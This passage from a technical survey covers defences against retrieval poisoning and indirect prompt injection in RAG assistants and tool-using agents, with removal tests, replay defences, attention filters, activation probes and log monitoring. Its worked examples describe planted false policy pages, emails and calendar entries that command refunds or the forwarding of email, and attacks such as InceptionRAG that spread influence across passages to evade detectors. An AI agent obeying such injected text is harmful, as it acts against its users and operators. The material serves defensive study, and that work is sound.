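An investigator could instead ask the model which passages it used and get an answer in seconds. When Wang and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o on Natural Questions, it identified 88% of the planted passages. The share fell to 50% when the planted text included an instruction not to cite it. TracLLM relies on changes in the answer's probability rather than on the model's own account.

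### Answering from each passage alone

The fastest method in the table is also the simplest, and it is almost as accurate as TracLLM. It gives the model one passage at a time and checks how probable the original answer is. Other copies of the false claim can't mask a passage's influence, because the model doesn't see them. PoisonedRAG's passages are also easy to identify this way, since each has to produce the attacker's answer by itself.

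The method fails when an answer depends on the combination of two passages. If one says that Alice is taller than Bob and another that Bob is taller than Charlie, neither alone shows that Alice is taller than Charlie. Wang and colleagues planted pairs of texts that produced a false answer only together, and tested them on GPT-4o-mini. Scoring each passage alone found 36% of them, while TracLLM found 91%. Because GPT-4o-mini is a closed model, they compared the wording of its answers instead of using token probabilities.

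RobustRAG, a defence from 2024, uses the same isolation to prevent attacks. The model answers the question once for each passage, using only that passage, and the system combines the answers, for example by keeping only words that appear in enough of them. A planted passage can change only one of these separate answers, even if it is persuasive or includes an instruction to ignore the other documents.

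The protection fails once planted passages produce most of the answers. An attacker who controls three of five passages can choose the result of a simple majority vote, and PoisonedRAG plants five.

The attacker often needs fewer than three planted passages, because passages that don't address the question aren't counted. In the returns example, only one genuine page gives the return period, so two planted pages would outnumber it even if the other two passages retrieved were genuine pages about receipts and packing. The company could require at least three matching answers, but then the assistant could never report a policy that appears on only one page. Isolation therefore suits subjects that many independent sources cover. It also makes it harder to answer questions that require combining facts from several passages.

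### Why high influence doesn't prove abuse

The main objection to all these methods is that a useful passage is also supposed to change the answer. Before the attack, the official policy was probably the reason the assistant said "30 days", and removing it would have made that answer much less likely. If a company set an alarm for every influential passage, it would go off for nearly every question on which retrieval helped.

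The true and false updates to the returns policy have identical wording, so a text scanner can't tell them apart. They also have exactly the same influence if the question and the other passages are the same.

An influential passage can also be wrong without being an attack. Google's AI Overviews once suggested adding glue to pizza sauce to stop the cheese sliding off, because the retrieved text included a joke comment from Reddit. Wang and colleagues cite this as an error their method can trace. Finding the comment would explain the bad answer, but nobody had posted it to manipulate Google.

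TracLLM also returns a fixed number of passages, even when none of them is planted. In tests with only one planted passage per question, it returned five passages. The planted one was among them 92% of the time, but at least four of the five were always false positives.

A planted passage can still have a low influence score. Each of the two planted pages scored only 0.02 in the leave-one-out test, which removes one passage at a time. A planted page would also score low if the model would make the false claim without it.

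High influence is therefore a reason to check a source. It can direct an investigator to document 905 instead of the pages about receipts and packing, and she can then look up who added it and when. (Attention-based scores, which try to estimate influence more cheaply, face the same objection.)

### Comparing retrieved text with the user's request

The user's request should be the main reason for any important action an agent takes. A defence can therefore judge whether the influence of retrieved text is legitimate by comparing it with the influence of the request.

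Suppose an employee asks the shop's agent to summarise today's emails about returns. One email contains a command to issue a refund, and the agent is about to obey it. CausalArmor would handle this in six steps:

1. It checks whether the proposed action is one that the operator considers sensitive, such as sending a message or paying money. If not, the action goes ahead.
2. It measures the log probability of the action with the full context, then without the employee's request, then without each piece of retrieved text.
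3. It divides each drop by the number of tokens in the action, so that long and short actions are comparable.
4. It flags any retrieved text whose influence is greater than that of the request, minus a margin that the operator can set.
5. A second model rewrites the flagged text to remove commands while keeping facts.
6. The system blanks out the agent's reasoning since that text first appeared, and the agent chooses its action again.

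If the refund has a probability of 0.80 with everything present, 0.70 without the employee's request and 0.01 without the email, the request's influence is about 0.13 and the email's is about 4.38. Dividing both by the action's length doesn't change which is larger, so the email is flagged at the default margin of zero. A larger margin would flag more text.

The last step is necessary because the agent may already have accepted the command in its notes to itself. When Kim and colleagues kept those notes, average attack success rose from 0.29% to 1.75%.

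CausalArmor can protect a closed model because a smaller open model does the scoring. Kim and colleagues used Gemma 3 12B and found that CausalArmor stopped nearly all attacks on an agent built on Gemini 3 Pro when the scoring model had more than about 12 billion parameters. CausalArmor can score all versions of the context in one batch, and it runs the slower rewriting step only when it flags something.

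CausalArmor was also tested in a simulated shop against an attacker that could alter the product catalogue, follow the conversation and adapt the injected text to it. Attacks on the Gemini 3 Pro agent succeeded 88.87% of the time without a defence and 3.65% with CausalArmor. The share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 73.57% to 70.96%.

CausalArmor still removes one piece of text at a time, which could be a problem when passages are redundant. If two emails contain the same command, removing either one might change little, and the system would flag them only if the employee's request had even less influence. Kim and colleagues argue that attacks usually depend on one decisive piece of text, but they accept that an attacker could in theory spread the influence across several. They suggest testing groups of passages in future.

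### Replaying the agent's decision

Removing an entire email can also remove facts the agent needs, such as an order number. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps the facts and weakens anything that sounds like a command. A language model turns structured data into ordinary sentences and rewrites instructions as descriptions, so an instruction to send a report becomes a statement that the text calls for sending one. AttriGuard then has the agent choose its next action again, with its past actions unchanged. If the agent doesn't choose the action it first proposed, AttriGuard blocks that action.

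The original run still uses the unaltered text, so the rewriting doesn't garble the details of actions that pass. The method requires only the agent's actions, not token probabilities. An agent may word the same email differently each time, so a second model judges whether small differences between the two actions matter.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSentry*, use up to four versions of each decision. They combine either the user's request or a fixed question, which asks whether the retrieved text is trying to control the agent, with either the original text or a copy without the commands. The most important comparison keeps the user's request and changes only the text:

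score = share of runs proposing the action with the original text − share proposing it with the cleaned text

The published tests use one run of each kind, so the score is 1 if the action disappears and 0 if it remains. AgentSentry also requires evidence from the fixed question before it treats a score of 1 as an attack. It then continues the task with the cleaned text instead of stopping.

In one test, a user asked an agent to schedule a lunch, and a calendar entry contained a command to read and forward her email. AgentSentry let the agent look up a contact and create the event, because the agent also proposed these actions when the command was removed from the text. The agent proposed reading her unread email only when the command was present, so AgentSentry blocked that action, and the agent finished scheduling the lunch.

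AgentSentry also compares its scores across three consecutive steps to catch influence that builds up gradually. In a test of long tasks, attackers tried to make the agent collect more data than the user had asked for. They succeeded in 43 of 48 attacks without the comparison and in 7 with it.

All three teams used AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks involving banking, travel, Slack and office work. Each row below gives results from the defence's own paper:

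| Defence and agent model | Attack success, without → with defence | Ordinary tasks completed, without → with defence | Time per task under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CausalArmor, Gemini 3 Pro | 6.5% → 0.1% | 92.8% → 86.6% | 1.5 times as long |
| AttriGuard, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9% → 0% | 57.6% → 67.4% | 2.8 times as long |
| AgentSentry, Qwen3-Max | 33.2% → 0% | 85.6% → 80.4% | 1.9 times as long |

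The rows can't be used to rank the defenses, because the teams used different models and attacks. When there was no attack, tasks took 1.22 times as long with CausalArmor and 2.22 times as long with AgentSentry. AttriGuard didn't always improve performance on ordinary tasks. On Llama 3.3 70B, the share completed fell from 59.8% to 54.4%.

Zhang and colleagues, who built AgentSentry, tested all three defences on the same tasks with GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Qwen3-Max:

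| Defence | Average attack success, by model | Ordinary tasks in which it wrongly intervened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CausalArmor | 12.0–13.0% | 45–66% |
| AttriGuard | 1.5–7.3% | 21–26% |
| AgentSentry | 0% | 2–5% |

The rival defences did much worse here than in their own papers. Zhang and colleagues stood to benefit from that result, but the choice of models may also explain part of it. Kim and colleagues found that a stand-in model related to the agent's own gave the best balance of security and speed, and Gemma is related to Gemini, not to GPT-4o. A success rate near zero in one paper may therefore not carry over to another agent.

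AgentSentry stopped all 949 attacks on each model, which is consistent with a true attack success rate of up to 0.39% at 95% confidence. But in a separate test of 96 longer tasks, 11 attacks succeeded (11.46%), often because the injected text and its effect were many steps apart.

Attackers who know the defence can also adapt to it. He and colleagues gave an automated attacker 200 attempts at each of 61 tasks. It beat AttriGuard on 6.56% of tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 9.84% with Llama 3.3 70B. Every successful attack aimed to make the agent visit a particular website, and a mild hint that more information was available there was enough. The visit looked like a reasonable part of the user's task, so the agent still made it in the replay.

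### Why facts are harder to judge than actions

A request provides a standard for judging an agent's actions. For example, a request to summarise emails gives the agent no reason to issue a refund. If the agent proposes one, something else must be responsible, and a removal test can find it.

A question provides no such standard for its answer. "30 days" and "90 days" fit the question "How long do I have to return a product?" equally well, so the number has to come from somewhere else, normally a retrieved page. Comparing the question's influence with the page's would give much the same result whether the page was genuine or planted. CausalArmor checks only sensitive actions, and He and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks that only change what the model writes.

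The same difficulty arises when an action depends on a fact. If an employee tells an agent to pay an invoice, the request justifies a payment, but the account number comes from the invoice. An attacker can change that number without adding a command, and the agent would have a good reason to pay either way. He and colleagues also exclude cases where the user lets untrusted text fully determine the detail that the attacker wants to change.

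AgentSentry has the same weakness. In a test of attacks designed to evade it, 19 worked on an undefended agent, and two of those also worked against AgentSentry. Both attacks planted a false recipient as ordinary data. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that replaying a decision doesn't show whether a plausible value is true.

This gap may matter more as models improve at resisting commands. Comparing a passage's influence with that of the user's request works best against commands, but the GPT-5.2 agent in Choi and colleagues' tests already resisted those almost completely. Injected data still succeeded against it about half the time.

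## Reading influence from attention and activations

Removal tests are slow because they run the model many times. A faster method is to read the attention weights and activations that the model computes anyway while it writes an answer. Attention weights control how much the model draws on each earlier token as it writes the next one. If the assistant writes "90", a large weight on the "90" in document 905 suggests that the number came from there. Activations are the intermediate results of the model's layers, which process text in series. For every token, each layer produces a list of numbers, often thousands, and passes it to the next layer.

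A company that runs an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, can record its attention and activations. A customer of a closed service usually can't, because the service returns only text, but the provider can. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) mentions classifiers at OpenAI and Anthropic that use activations to catch harmful requests. As with removal tests, a customer can use a smaller open model as a stand-in.

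### The Attention-Variance Filter

If one planted page among ten determines the answer, the model should attend to it more than to the other nine. Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Stealth Lens*, built a filter on this idea. It uses the Normalized Passage Attention Score (NPAS), which is the percentage of the attention on all retrieved passages that goes to one of them:

score(T) = Σ A[i, j], summed over every answer token i and the α most-attended tokens j in passage T

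NPAS(T) = 100 × score(T) / (sum of the scores of all k passages)

A[i, j] is the attention from answer token i to context token j, averaged over all layers and attention heads (parallel units within a layer, each with its own weights). Counting only the top five or ten tokens in each passage stops long passages from scoring highly just because they are long. Choudhary and colleagues also tested a version that counts every token.

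The Attention-Variance Filter then works as follows:

1. It scores all the retrieved passages and sorts them by score, because models tend to attend slightly more to text near the end of the context.
2. It computes the scores again and takes their variance.
3. If the variance is 26.2 or less, it stops.
4. Otherwise it removes the passage with the highest score and returns to step 2.
5. It also stops once it has removed as many passages as the operator thinks an attacker could control, which was one in ten in the main tests.

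The model then answers from the passages that remain. The threshold of 26.2 is the average variance for clean search results on one set of news questions, plus one standard deviation.

Suppose the returns assistant retrieves ten passages. The planted page receives 37% of the attention and the other nine receive 7% each. The average is 10%, so the variance is (27² + 9 × 3²) / 10 = 81, and the filter removes the planted page. If every share were between 9% and 12%, the variance would be close to 1 and the filter would remove nothing. When the other nine passages have equal shares, the filter removes a passage only if it receives at least about 25% of the attention.

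One test question asked how many of the six planned central towers of Barcelona's Sagrada Família were complete. The correct answer was five, but the planted passage gave three. Single tokens in that passage, such as "3" and "6", each received more attention than many entire genuine passages.

Choudhary and colleagues usually planted one passage among ten. Among attacks that had worked without a defence, the filter removed the planted passage 86% of the time. The filter also worked on natural-sounding text. Passages from *The RAG Paradox*, which are meant to look credible to people, succeeded against Llama 2 on 39.8% of the news questions without the filter and 1.8% with it. GPT-4o's attention weights aren't public, so the researchers used those of a small open model, Mistral-7B, and the same attack's success rate fell from 45.0% to 4.6%.

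The paper's headline result is that the filter gives up to about 20% higher accuracy under attack than earlier defences. That figure comes from a test in which Mistral-7B answered multiple-choice questions with a hidden command in the context. It got 77.2% right with the filter and 57.0% with a version of RobustRAG that answers from each passage separately. Across 30 comparisons with that version, the filter gave higher accuracy in 17, but RobustRAG let fewer attacks through in 23. On average, attacks succeeded 5.84% of the time with the filter and 3.97% with RobustRAG.

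Length may explain part of the filter's success against PoisonedRAG. The researchers repeated the planted text within each passage, which made it about twice as long as a genuine one. A longer passage receives more attention when the filter counts every token. With Llama 2 on the multiple-choice questions, the filter found 77% of PoisonedRAG's passages when it counted every token and 47% when it counted only five. Length can't explain all of the filter's success, because it also caught hidden commands in passages of ordinary length.

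### When a genuine page stands out

The filter removed a passage from 24% of clean result sets on average, and from 36% on Natural Questions. In the tests, accuracy without an attack fell by only about 4 to 6 percentage points, because the remaining passages usually contained the answer too. Choudhary and colleagues explicitly assume that the genuine passages agree and that at least two of them support the correct answer.

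That assumption fails for the returns question because only document 118 gives the 30-day limit. Even without an attack, document 118 could easily be the page with 37% of the attention, and the filter would remove it. If one genuine page says 30 days and one planted page says 90, attention can't show which is right, and Choudhary and colleagues say that no defence of this kind can tell them apart without outside information.

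Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Bites*, measured the same concentration of attention with entropy, which is high when the passages have similar shares and low when one dominates:

H = −Σ wₖ log wₖ

Here wₖ is passage k's share of the attention, adjusted for the passage's length. The entropy is 1.61 when five passages have equal shares, and 0.78 when one has 80% and the other four have 5% each. Ren and colleagues trained a simple classifier on this entropy and related measures. In each poisoned case, two of the five passages came from PoisonedRAG. The classifier's AUC was 0.83 to 0.93, depending on the question set, when the model answered each question ten times, and 0.80 to 0.88 when it answered once. RevPRAG, an earlier detector that reads activations, scored 0.71 to 0.75 in the same tests.

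All three question sets require facts from several documents, so a correct answer normally spreads the model's attention across them. A question about a returns period needs one fact from one page, so attention would probably be concentrated even when that page is genuine. The method was also only modestly better than asking a model to judge the retrieved text. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, reached an AUC of 0.79 to 0.85 on that task without special training.

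### Attacks that spread the attention

Choudhary and colleagues also attacked their own filter by searching for text that still produced the false answer but evened out the attention across passages. Success rates ranged from 10% to 35%, depending on the model, method and question set, and averaged 22%. These rates are rough because each comes from only 20 questions. Most were questions on which the original attack had worked. The highest rate, 35%, is seven successes out of 20, which is consistent with a true rate from about 18% to 57%.

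The search took 1.7 to 5.2 hours per question on a powerful graphics processor. It also required access to the model's internals and the exact genuine passages the system would retrieve. Choudhary and colleagues concluded that evading the filter was possible but impractical on a large scale.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InceptionRAG*, weakened that conclusion. Their attack divides its effect between passages that each look harmless and don't state the false answer to the question. The model reaches the answer only by combining them. The researchers planted two passages among ten and used Gemini 2.0 Flash to answer:

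| Attack and defence | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InceptionRAG, no defence | 88.0% | 90.3% | 83.3% |
| InceptionRAG, attention filter | 72.3% | 75.3% | 60.0% |
| PoisonedRAG, attention filter | 16.7% | 49.0% | 36.7% |
| Hidden command, attention filter | 9.2% | 13.6% | 20.4% |

The attacker couldn't see the model's internals. An initial search took from 38 minutes to about four hours for each model and question set. After that, the attack needed at most 25 queries per question. When the filter blocked an attempt, the search could try other versions against it, so the second row describes an attacker who can test against the defence.

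PoisonedRAG also did much better here than in Choudhary and colleagues' tests, and having two planted passages may be part of the reason. If two pages equally share the 37% of attention that one page had in the earlier example, the variance falls from 81 to about 18, which is below the threshold, so the filter would leave both in place. Two passages out of ten are still well within the minority that the filter is supposed to handle.

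Some other defences did better against InceptionRAG. The RAGDefender filter held the attack's success rate to between 24.4% and 42.3%. FilterRAG, which looks for unusual concentrations of keywords, cut it to 15.3% on HotpotQA but only to 57.0% on MS MARCO. Having the model answer from each document separately also reduced the attack's success, because the model could no longer combine the planted passages, but it made ordinary answers on HotpotQA markedly worse.

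Better reasoning may make a model more vulnerable to this kind of attack, because the model has to connect the planted passages to reach the false answer. On Natural Questions, the attack succeeded 88.0% of the time against Gemini 2.0 Flash and 46.0% against the much smaller Llama 2 7B, though the two models differ in more than reasoning ability.

### Detecting outliers without examples of attacks

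A classifier trained on PoisonedRAG may not recognise a new attack. In *Towards Unsupervised Adversarial Document Detection in Retrieval Augmented Generation Systems*, Levi (2026) tried to avoid this by learning only what clean documents look like. For each of 100 HotpotQA questions, Llama 3.1 8B summarised up to ten sets of five genuine documents. Levi then replaced one to three documents in each set with planted texts from PoisonedRAG, had the model summarise the sets again, and used a statistical outlier test to compare the results with the clean ones.

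| Indicator | What it measures | Cases flagged, out of 2,496 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uncertainty | How unsure the model was of its wording | 2,010 (80.5%) |
| Output embeddings | How far the summary's meaning was from that of the clean summaries | 1,972 (79.0%) |
| Activations | How far the last layer's numbers were from those for clean documents | 1,950 (78.1%) |

All three indicators missed the same 486 cases, or 19.5%. In the published counts, embeddings and activations flagged nothing that uncertainty had missed, although Levi describes the three as complementary. This is good news for customers of closed services, who can always compute embeddings of the output and can sometimes get the token probabilities needed to measure uncertainty. Summaries worked as well as answers to the target question, so a defender could screen documents without knowing which question an attacker had chosen.

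Levi calls the study preliminary and didn't measure false positives. The 80.5% is hard to interpret without a false positive rate, because a detector that also flagged four out of five harmless documents could get the same result. False positives could be common, since the ten clean selections for a question came from the same small set of documents and probably produced similar summaries. A genuine new page might stand out from them as a planted one does.

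It is also unclear whether planted documents make a model more or less uncertain. Levi attributes the signal to greater uncertainty, but Ren and colleagues found that their model was more confident in its poisoned answers and that repeated answers to the same question varied less. The results might differ because their model was answering questions, while Levi's was mostly summarising documents that contradicted each other. An operator who looked only for uncertain answers would miss the attacks that Ren and colleagues studied.

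### How models represent injected commands

Hidden commands are easier to find in activations than false statements. The usual tool is a linear probe, a classifier that multiplies each number in a layer's activations by a learned weight and adds up the results. Dong and colleagues trained probes on agents doing AgentDojo tasks. The probes read the activations after a tool had returned a result but before the agent wrote anything, and predicted whether the result contained an injected command.

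They tested eight open-weight models, ranging from 2 billion parameters to 2.8 trillion (Kimi K3). The probes had an AUC between 0.93 and 0.98 on kinds of attack, task and agent instructions that were absent from their training data. These figures are slightly inflated, because the researchers reported results from the layer that did best on the test data. A probe on the small model Qwen3-8B did about as well on other agents' records as those agents' own probes, so it might be able to monitor a closed model.

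Agents can obey an injected command even when their activations show that it is present. Dong and colleagues rewrote injected commands until an agent obeyed them, and the probe still identified them almost perfectly, with an AUC of at least 0.99 on both models tested. When the researchers used the probe to trigger a short warning in the agent's reasoning, attack success on Qwen3.5-27B fell from 34.6% to zero. However, neither of their adapted attacks directly optimised text to fool the probe, as a determined attacker would try to do.

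In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) investigated where in a model this information starts to affect what the agent does. They gave models the same command either as a request to carry out or as part of a note to summarise. Some versions had quotation marks, and the strictest test reversed the link between quotation marks and role so that a probe relying on punctuation would fail. The probe still reached an AUC of 0.924 on Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.918 on Llama-3.1-8B. A classifier using only features such as length and punctuation scored 0.508, close to guessing.

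The researchers then took pairs of requests, one needing a weather tool and the other a calculator, and copied part of Qwen's activations from one run into the other. The part they copied lay along the direction that separates instructions from data. At layers 8 to 16, this never changed the model's choice of tool, but at layers 18 to 22, out of 28, it changed 82% to 98% of choices. Copying everything except that part changed only 4% to 7%. "Before" in the paper's title therefore refers to depth in the network, since a probe can read a command's role at earlier layers than those where changing it affects the choice. Yu and colleagues caution that this doesn't establish how an unaltered model uses the same direction.

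Detection carried over between tool results, Slack messages and stored memory much better than intervention did. After the researchers removed channel-identifying information from Qwen's activations, the probe's AUC fell only from 0.972 to 0.958. In another test, the role became readable later in the network for memory than for tool results. On unfamiliar prompt wording, the probe for tool results was perfect by layer 4, where the memory probe was right 59% of the time. The memory probe peaked at 95% at layer 24.

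Preventing attacks by changing the activations required a separate correction for each channel. A correction learned from tool results cut the success rate of tool-result attacks from 85.2% to 15.4% but barely helped against attacks through Slack or memory. A correction learned from memory cut the success rate of memory attacks from 62.4% to 18.5% on Qwen, and a separate one cut it from 58.7% to 19.8% on Llama. On Gemma-2-9B, the researchers tested a correction only on Slack, where it cut the success rate from 82.5% to 34.0%.

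The corrections were also weak against attackers who adapted. On Llama, attack success was 26.3% without the correction and 27.4% with it. On Qwen, the correction for tool results reduced attack success from 85.1% to 8.5% for plain commands, but only from 74.2% to 62.1% for commands disguised to conceal their meaning. The disguised commands were harder to tell from harmless text along that direction, though another direction, learned from disguised examples, recovered part of the effect.

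### Whether influence must leave a trace

Choudhary and colleagues argue that an attacker faces a basic trade-off, because a few planted passages can't control an answer without influencing it abnormally. This is partly true, since a passage can't change the answer without changing some of the model's internal numbers. But attention is only an approximate guide to influence, as they acknowledge, and InceptionRAG shows that an answer can be wrong without any single passage drawing enough attention to trigger the filter. Choudhary and colleagues also leave open whether an attacker could produce a trace that would take too much computation to find.

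The larger problem, as with removal tests, is that genuine passages have influence too. In the same context, a genuine update and a false one with the same wording produce the same attention weights and activations. Commands are easier to judge, because a genuine returns page is unlikely to contain an instruction for an agent to forward someone's email.

For statements of fact, a detector could instead look for signs that the model represents them as false. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested this with false facts supplied in a system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. They trained probes on ordinary true and false statements and applied them to Llama 3.3 70B. The probes mostly classified the false facts as true and the correct versions as false. The exceptions were the most blatant falsehoods, such as a wrong law of gravity.

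In a stricter test on a smaller model, the researchers trained probes specifically to separate planted falsehoods from true statements, and the probes identified most of the falsehoods supplied by prompt. The information was still present, but finding it required statements already labelled true or false. The prompts were also written to be as convincing as possible, so a retrieved page might affect a model differently.

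A probe's reading can also change with the conversation. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that a model can represent a statement as factual at the start and as non-factual by the end, or the reverse. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) distinguishes grounding in the context from factual correctness. The 90-day answer would pass a probe for grounding, just as it passes a groundedness check.

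Text that contradicts what the model learned in training may leave a clearer trace. *How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) compared how four models represented true and false statements with and without added text. Text that contradicted a model's knowledge changed the direction separating true from false more than text that agreed with it. That could help a detector catch a false claim about a famous building, but not one about a particular shop's returns policy, which the model is unlikely to have learned.

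## Watching for patterns across queries and over time

Suppose the planted page, document 905, ranked in the top three for most questions about returns two days after it entered the corpus. No single request would show this, but an engineer could see it by comparing this week's searches with last week's, without reading the page. Such comparisons need only logs and arithmetic, so a company that uses a closed model can make them too.

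### Changes in what the retriever returns

Four patterns can point to planted text. Each also has an ordinary explanation:

| Pattern | What the company must log | Innocent event that looks the same |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A new document ranks first for many questions | The rank of each document for every question, and the date it entered the corpus | The company publishes a page about a new product |
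| The first score is far above the second | Both scores, and the version of the embedding model | A customer types a question exactly as the help page words it |
| Many similar documents arrive together | The time, account and vector for each upload | Staff import an old help site |
| One source supplies most passages on a subject | The author or website of each passage | Only one department writes about that subject |

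Detecting the first pattern requires counting every appearance in the top three results, which is a broader count than its name suggests. Suppose customers ask 1,000 questions a day about returns. Document 905 goes from no appearances in the top three to 850 a day, while document 118, the official policy, falls from 900 to 150. Document 905 usually comes third, so an alarm that counted only first places would miss it. The fall in document 118's appearances is the stronger sign of abuse, because a page about a new product wouldn't normally push an established policy out of the results, although a genuine new returns policy would. If the attacker targets a question that only two customers ask each week, neither count changes enough to notice.

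The gap between the first two scores is a weaker signal. In the returns example, the scores are 0.81 and 0.79 both before and after the attack, so the gap doesn't change. It would widen if a careless attacker copied the question into his page and the page scored 0.95. But if he planted five such pages, they would fill the first five places with similar scores, and the large gap would come after the fifth result.

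Software can find a burst by comparing the vectors of documents that arrived in the same day or week. Searching for exact copies takes less computation, but Mohanty and colleagues note that a filter for identical files removes none of the PoisonedRAG passages, because a language model wrote each one separately. An attacker can also avoid creating a burst by uploading one page a month. A company that compares a whole year of uploads to catch this will find many innocent clusters, which a record of who started each import helps to explain.

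Answers about a returns policy normally rely on one source. Reliance on one source is a stronger sign of abuse when the system searches the open web, especially if answers on the subject used to draw on ten sites. Even without an attack, the user would benefit from knowing that a single page supports the answer.

### Test questions with known answers

A company can also write a list of questions with their correct answers and have software ask the assistant those questions every night. One might be "How long do I have to return a product?", with the answer "30 days". On the first night after document 905 arrives, the assistant answers "90 days" and the test fails, even if nobody suspects an attack.

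The software should save the search results with each answer, including candidates just below the cut-off, because a new page among those candidates is worth checking even when the answer is still right.

A test can also fail because the policy really changed, the company switched models, or the model happened to answer differently that night. Asking each question several times helps rule out the last cause. When the policy really changes, someone has to update the expected answer. If they copy it from the help pages, they may copy the planted 90 days, and the false answer will then pass the test every night. The expected answers should come directly from the policy team.

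The tests miss an attack on a question that isn't on the list. Suppose the attacker plants a page saying that customers can return gifts without a receipt. The page ranks highly for questions about gifts but not for the tested question, which still gets the right answer. If customers ask about 5,000 different things and the company tests 200, an attacker who chose at random would hit a tested question 4% of the time. The chance of catching him is higher if the company tests the questions where a false answer would do most harm, since an attacker is likely to target those too, and lower if he has seen the list. A nightly test also misses a page that he adds in the morning and deletes in the afternoon.

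### Replaying questions against an earlier corpus

Replay removes the need for known answers. The company keeps a copy of last week's search index, runs today's customer questions against both versions and looks for differences. For the returns question, it would find this:

| Rank | Last week's corpus | Today's corpus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 342, packing (0.81) | 342, packing (0.81) |
| 2 | 207, receipts (0.79) | 207, receipts (0.79) |
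| 3 | 118, official policy (0.77) | 905, planted page (0.78) |
| Answer | 30 days | 90 days |

The log of the customer's request listed only the three documents in the right-hand column. The replay also shows that the official policy used to be retrieved, and that the answer changed when it dropped out of the results. An engineer can now compare two pages and has reason to ask who wrote the newer one.

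Most of the work is searching, which takes far less computation than generating answers. If 2% of the day's 100,000 questions return different passages, the company needs to generate only 2,000 extra answers, using last week's passages. It should compare hashes of the text as well as document numbers, to catch an edit to document 118 itself.

Replay uses customers' questions, so it would cover the question about gifts as soon as someone asked it. But it can't test a question nobody has asked, such as one containing an attacker's secret trigger word.

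Replay also fails if the planted page is older than the saved copy, because both versions contain it. Planted text can stay in place for a long time. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked up older copies of web pages that contained injected commands in October 2025. Of the pages with an archived copy from three months earlier, 93% already contained a command, as did 66% of those with a copy from a year earlier. These figures probably overstate how long a typical injection lasts, because a search on one date is more likely to find long-lived text than text that was online for a day. But a week-old copy would still be too recent for many of these pages. An older copy would catch more planted pages but also show more differences caused by ordinary editing, so a company might keep copies from a week, a month and a year ago.

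Some differences come from the search software. Systems that search large corpora usually use approximate search, which checks only part of the index. On Natural Questions, Mohanty and colleagues found that the fastest setting returned 72% of the true top five passages, and the setting they used returned 98%. If the company rebuilds its index between the two dates, a few results may change even though the documents are the same.

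### Why most alarms are false

All these methods produce alarms that somebody has to check. Suppose a large service retrieves 1,000,000 passages a day, of which 10 are planted. Its detector catches 95% of planted passages and wrongly flags 1% of genuine ones:

real alarms = 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

false alarms = 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

So about 10,000 alarms contain nine or ten real ones, roughly one in 1,050. Checking them all at a minute each would take 21 people a full working day. Raising the detection rate from 95% to 100% would add half a real alarm a day, while cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would remove 9,000 false alarms.

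The assumed rate of ten in a million is close to what Khodayari and colleagues found on the web. They confirmed injected commands on 9,676 pages out of 1.2 billion web addresses, or about eight per million. A retriever could return such pages more or less often than others, so the rate among retrieved pages may differ.

The company could raise an alarm only when several signals agree, or check only the answers where a mistake would be expensive. The table assumes that each signal has the same error rates as before:

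| What raises an alarm | Real alarms | False alarms | Share that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One signal | 9.5 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| Two independent signals together | 9.0 | 100 | 8% |
| Three independent signals together | 8.6 | 1 | 90% |
| Two signals that share half their false alarms | 9.0 | 5,000 | 0.2% |
| One signal, high-stakes answers only | 4.75 | 100 | 4.5% |

Two signals are independent if an error by one doesn't make an error by the other more likely. The chance that both wrongly flag a genuine passage is then 1% of 1%, or 100 false alarms per million genuine passages. In the fourth row, the second signal repeats half of the first signal's false alarms, so it removes only the other half.

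The fourth row is closer to what a company should expect from the patterns described earlier. When a company launches a product, the new pages arrive together, rank first for many questions and come from one department, so a single cause sets off three signals. A failed test question would add more evidence, because a product launch rarely changes the right answer to an old question.

The last row assumes that 1% of the passages support answers about topics like refunds or bank details, and that this 1% includes half of the planted passages. One person could realistically check about 105 alarms a day, but the other five planted passages would go unexamined.

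Grouping alarms by document saves even more work. A million retrievals might involve only 20,000 different passages, since many customers ask the same things. A text scanner returns the same result for a passage every time, so a 1% error rate means about 200 passages to review, and the company need not review one again until its text changes. Influence scores can't be reused this way because they depend on the question. The scanner's detection rate also applies to passages rather than retrievals, so if the ten planted retrievals are all of one page, the scanner catches either all ten or none.

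### Three layers with a shared blind spot

Mohanty and colleagues designed their defence, TriShieldRAG, on the theory that a planted passage would have to get past three different checks:

1. An ingest guard scores each document for repetitive wording, stock phrases and copies of the target question. It blocks any document with a score of at least 0.5.
2. A retrieval scorer gives each remaining passage a trust score and drops those below 0.35.
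3. Three models from different companies (Claude, Mistral Small and Llama 3.2) answer from the passages that are left. If no two agree, the system discards the least trusted third of the passages, searches again and takes a second vote.

The trust score in the second layer is a weighted sum:

trust = 0.45 × provenance + 0.35 × consistency + 0.20 × relevance

Provenance depends on the document's source, consistency measures how much of the document's wording also appears in the other retrieved passages, and relevance is the score the retriever gave the document.

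The researchers first used PoisonedRAG's passages with the target question copied into each one. Then they left the question out and gave each document an ordinary title. The table gives the attack success rates:

| Corpus and planted text | No defence | TriShieldRAG |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Natural Questions, question copied | 79% | 1% |
| Natural Questions, question left out | 56% | 62% |
| HotpotQA, question copied | 89% | 10% |
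| HotpotQA, question left out | 86% | 85% |

The ingest guard had blocked the planted documents almost entirely because of the copied question, which gave each one a score of exactly 0.5, the minimum for blocking. Without the copied question, the guard blocked none of the 500 documents on any of three corpora.

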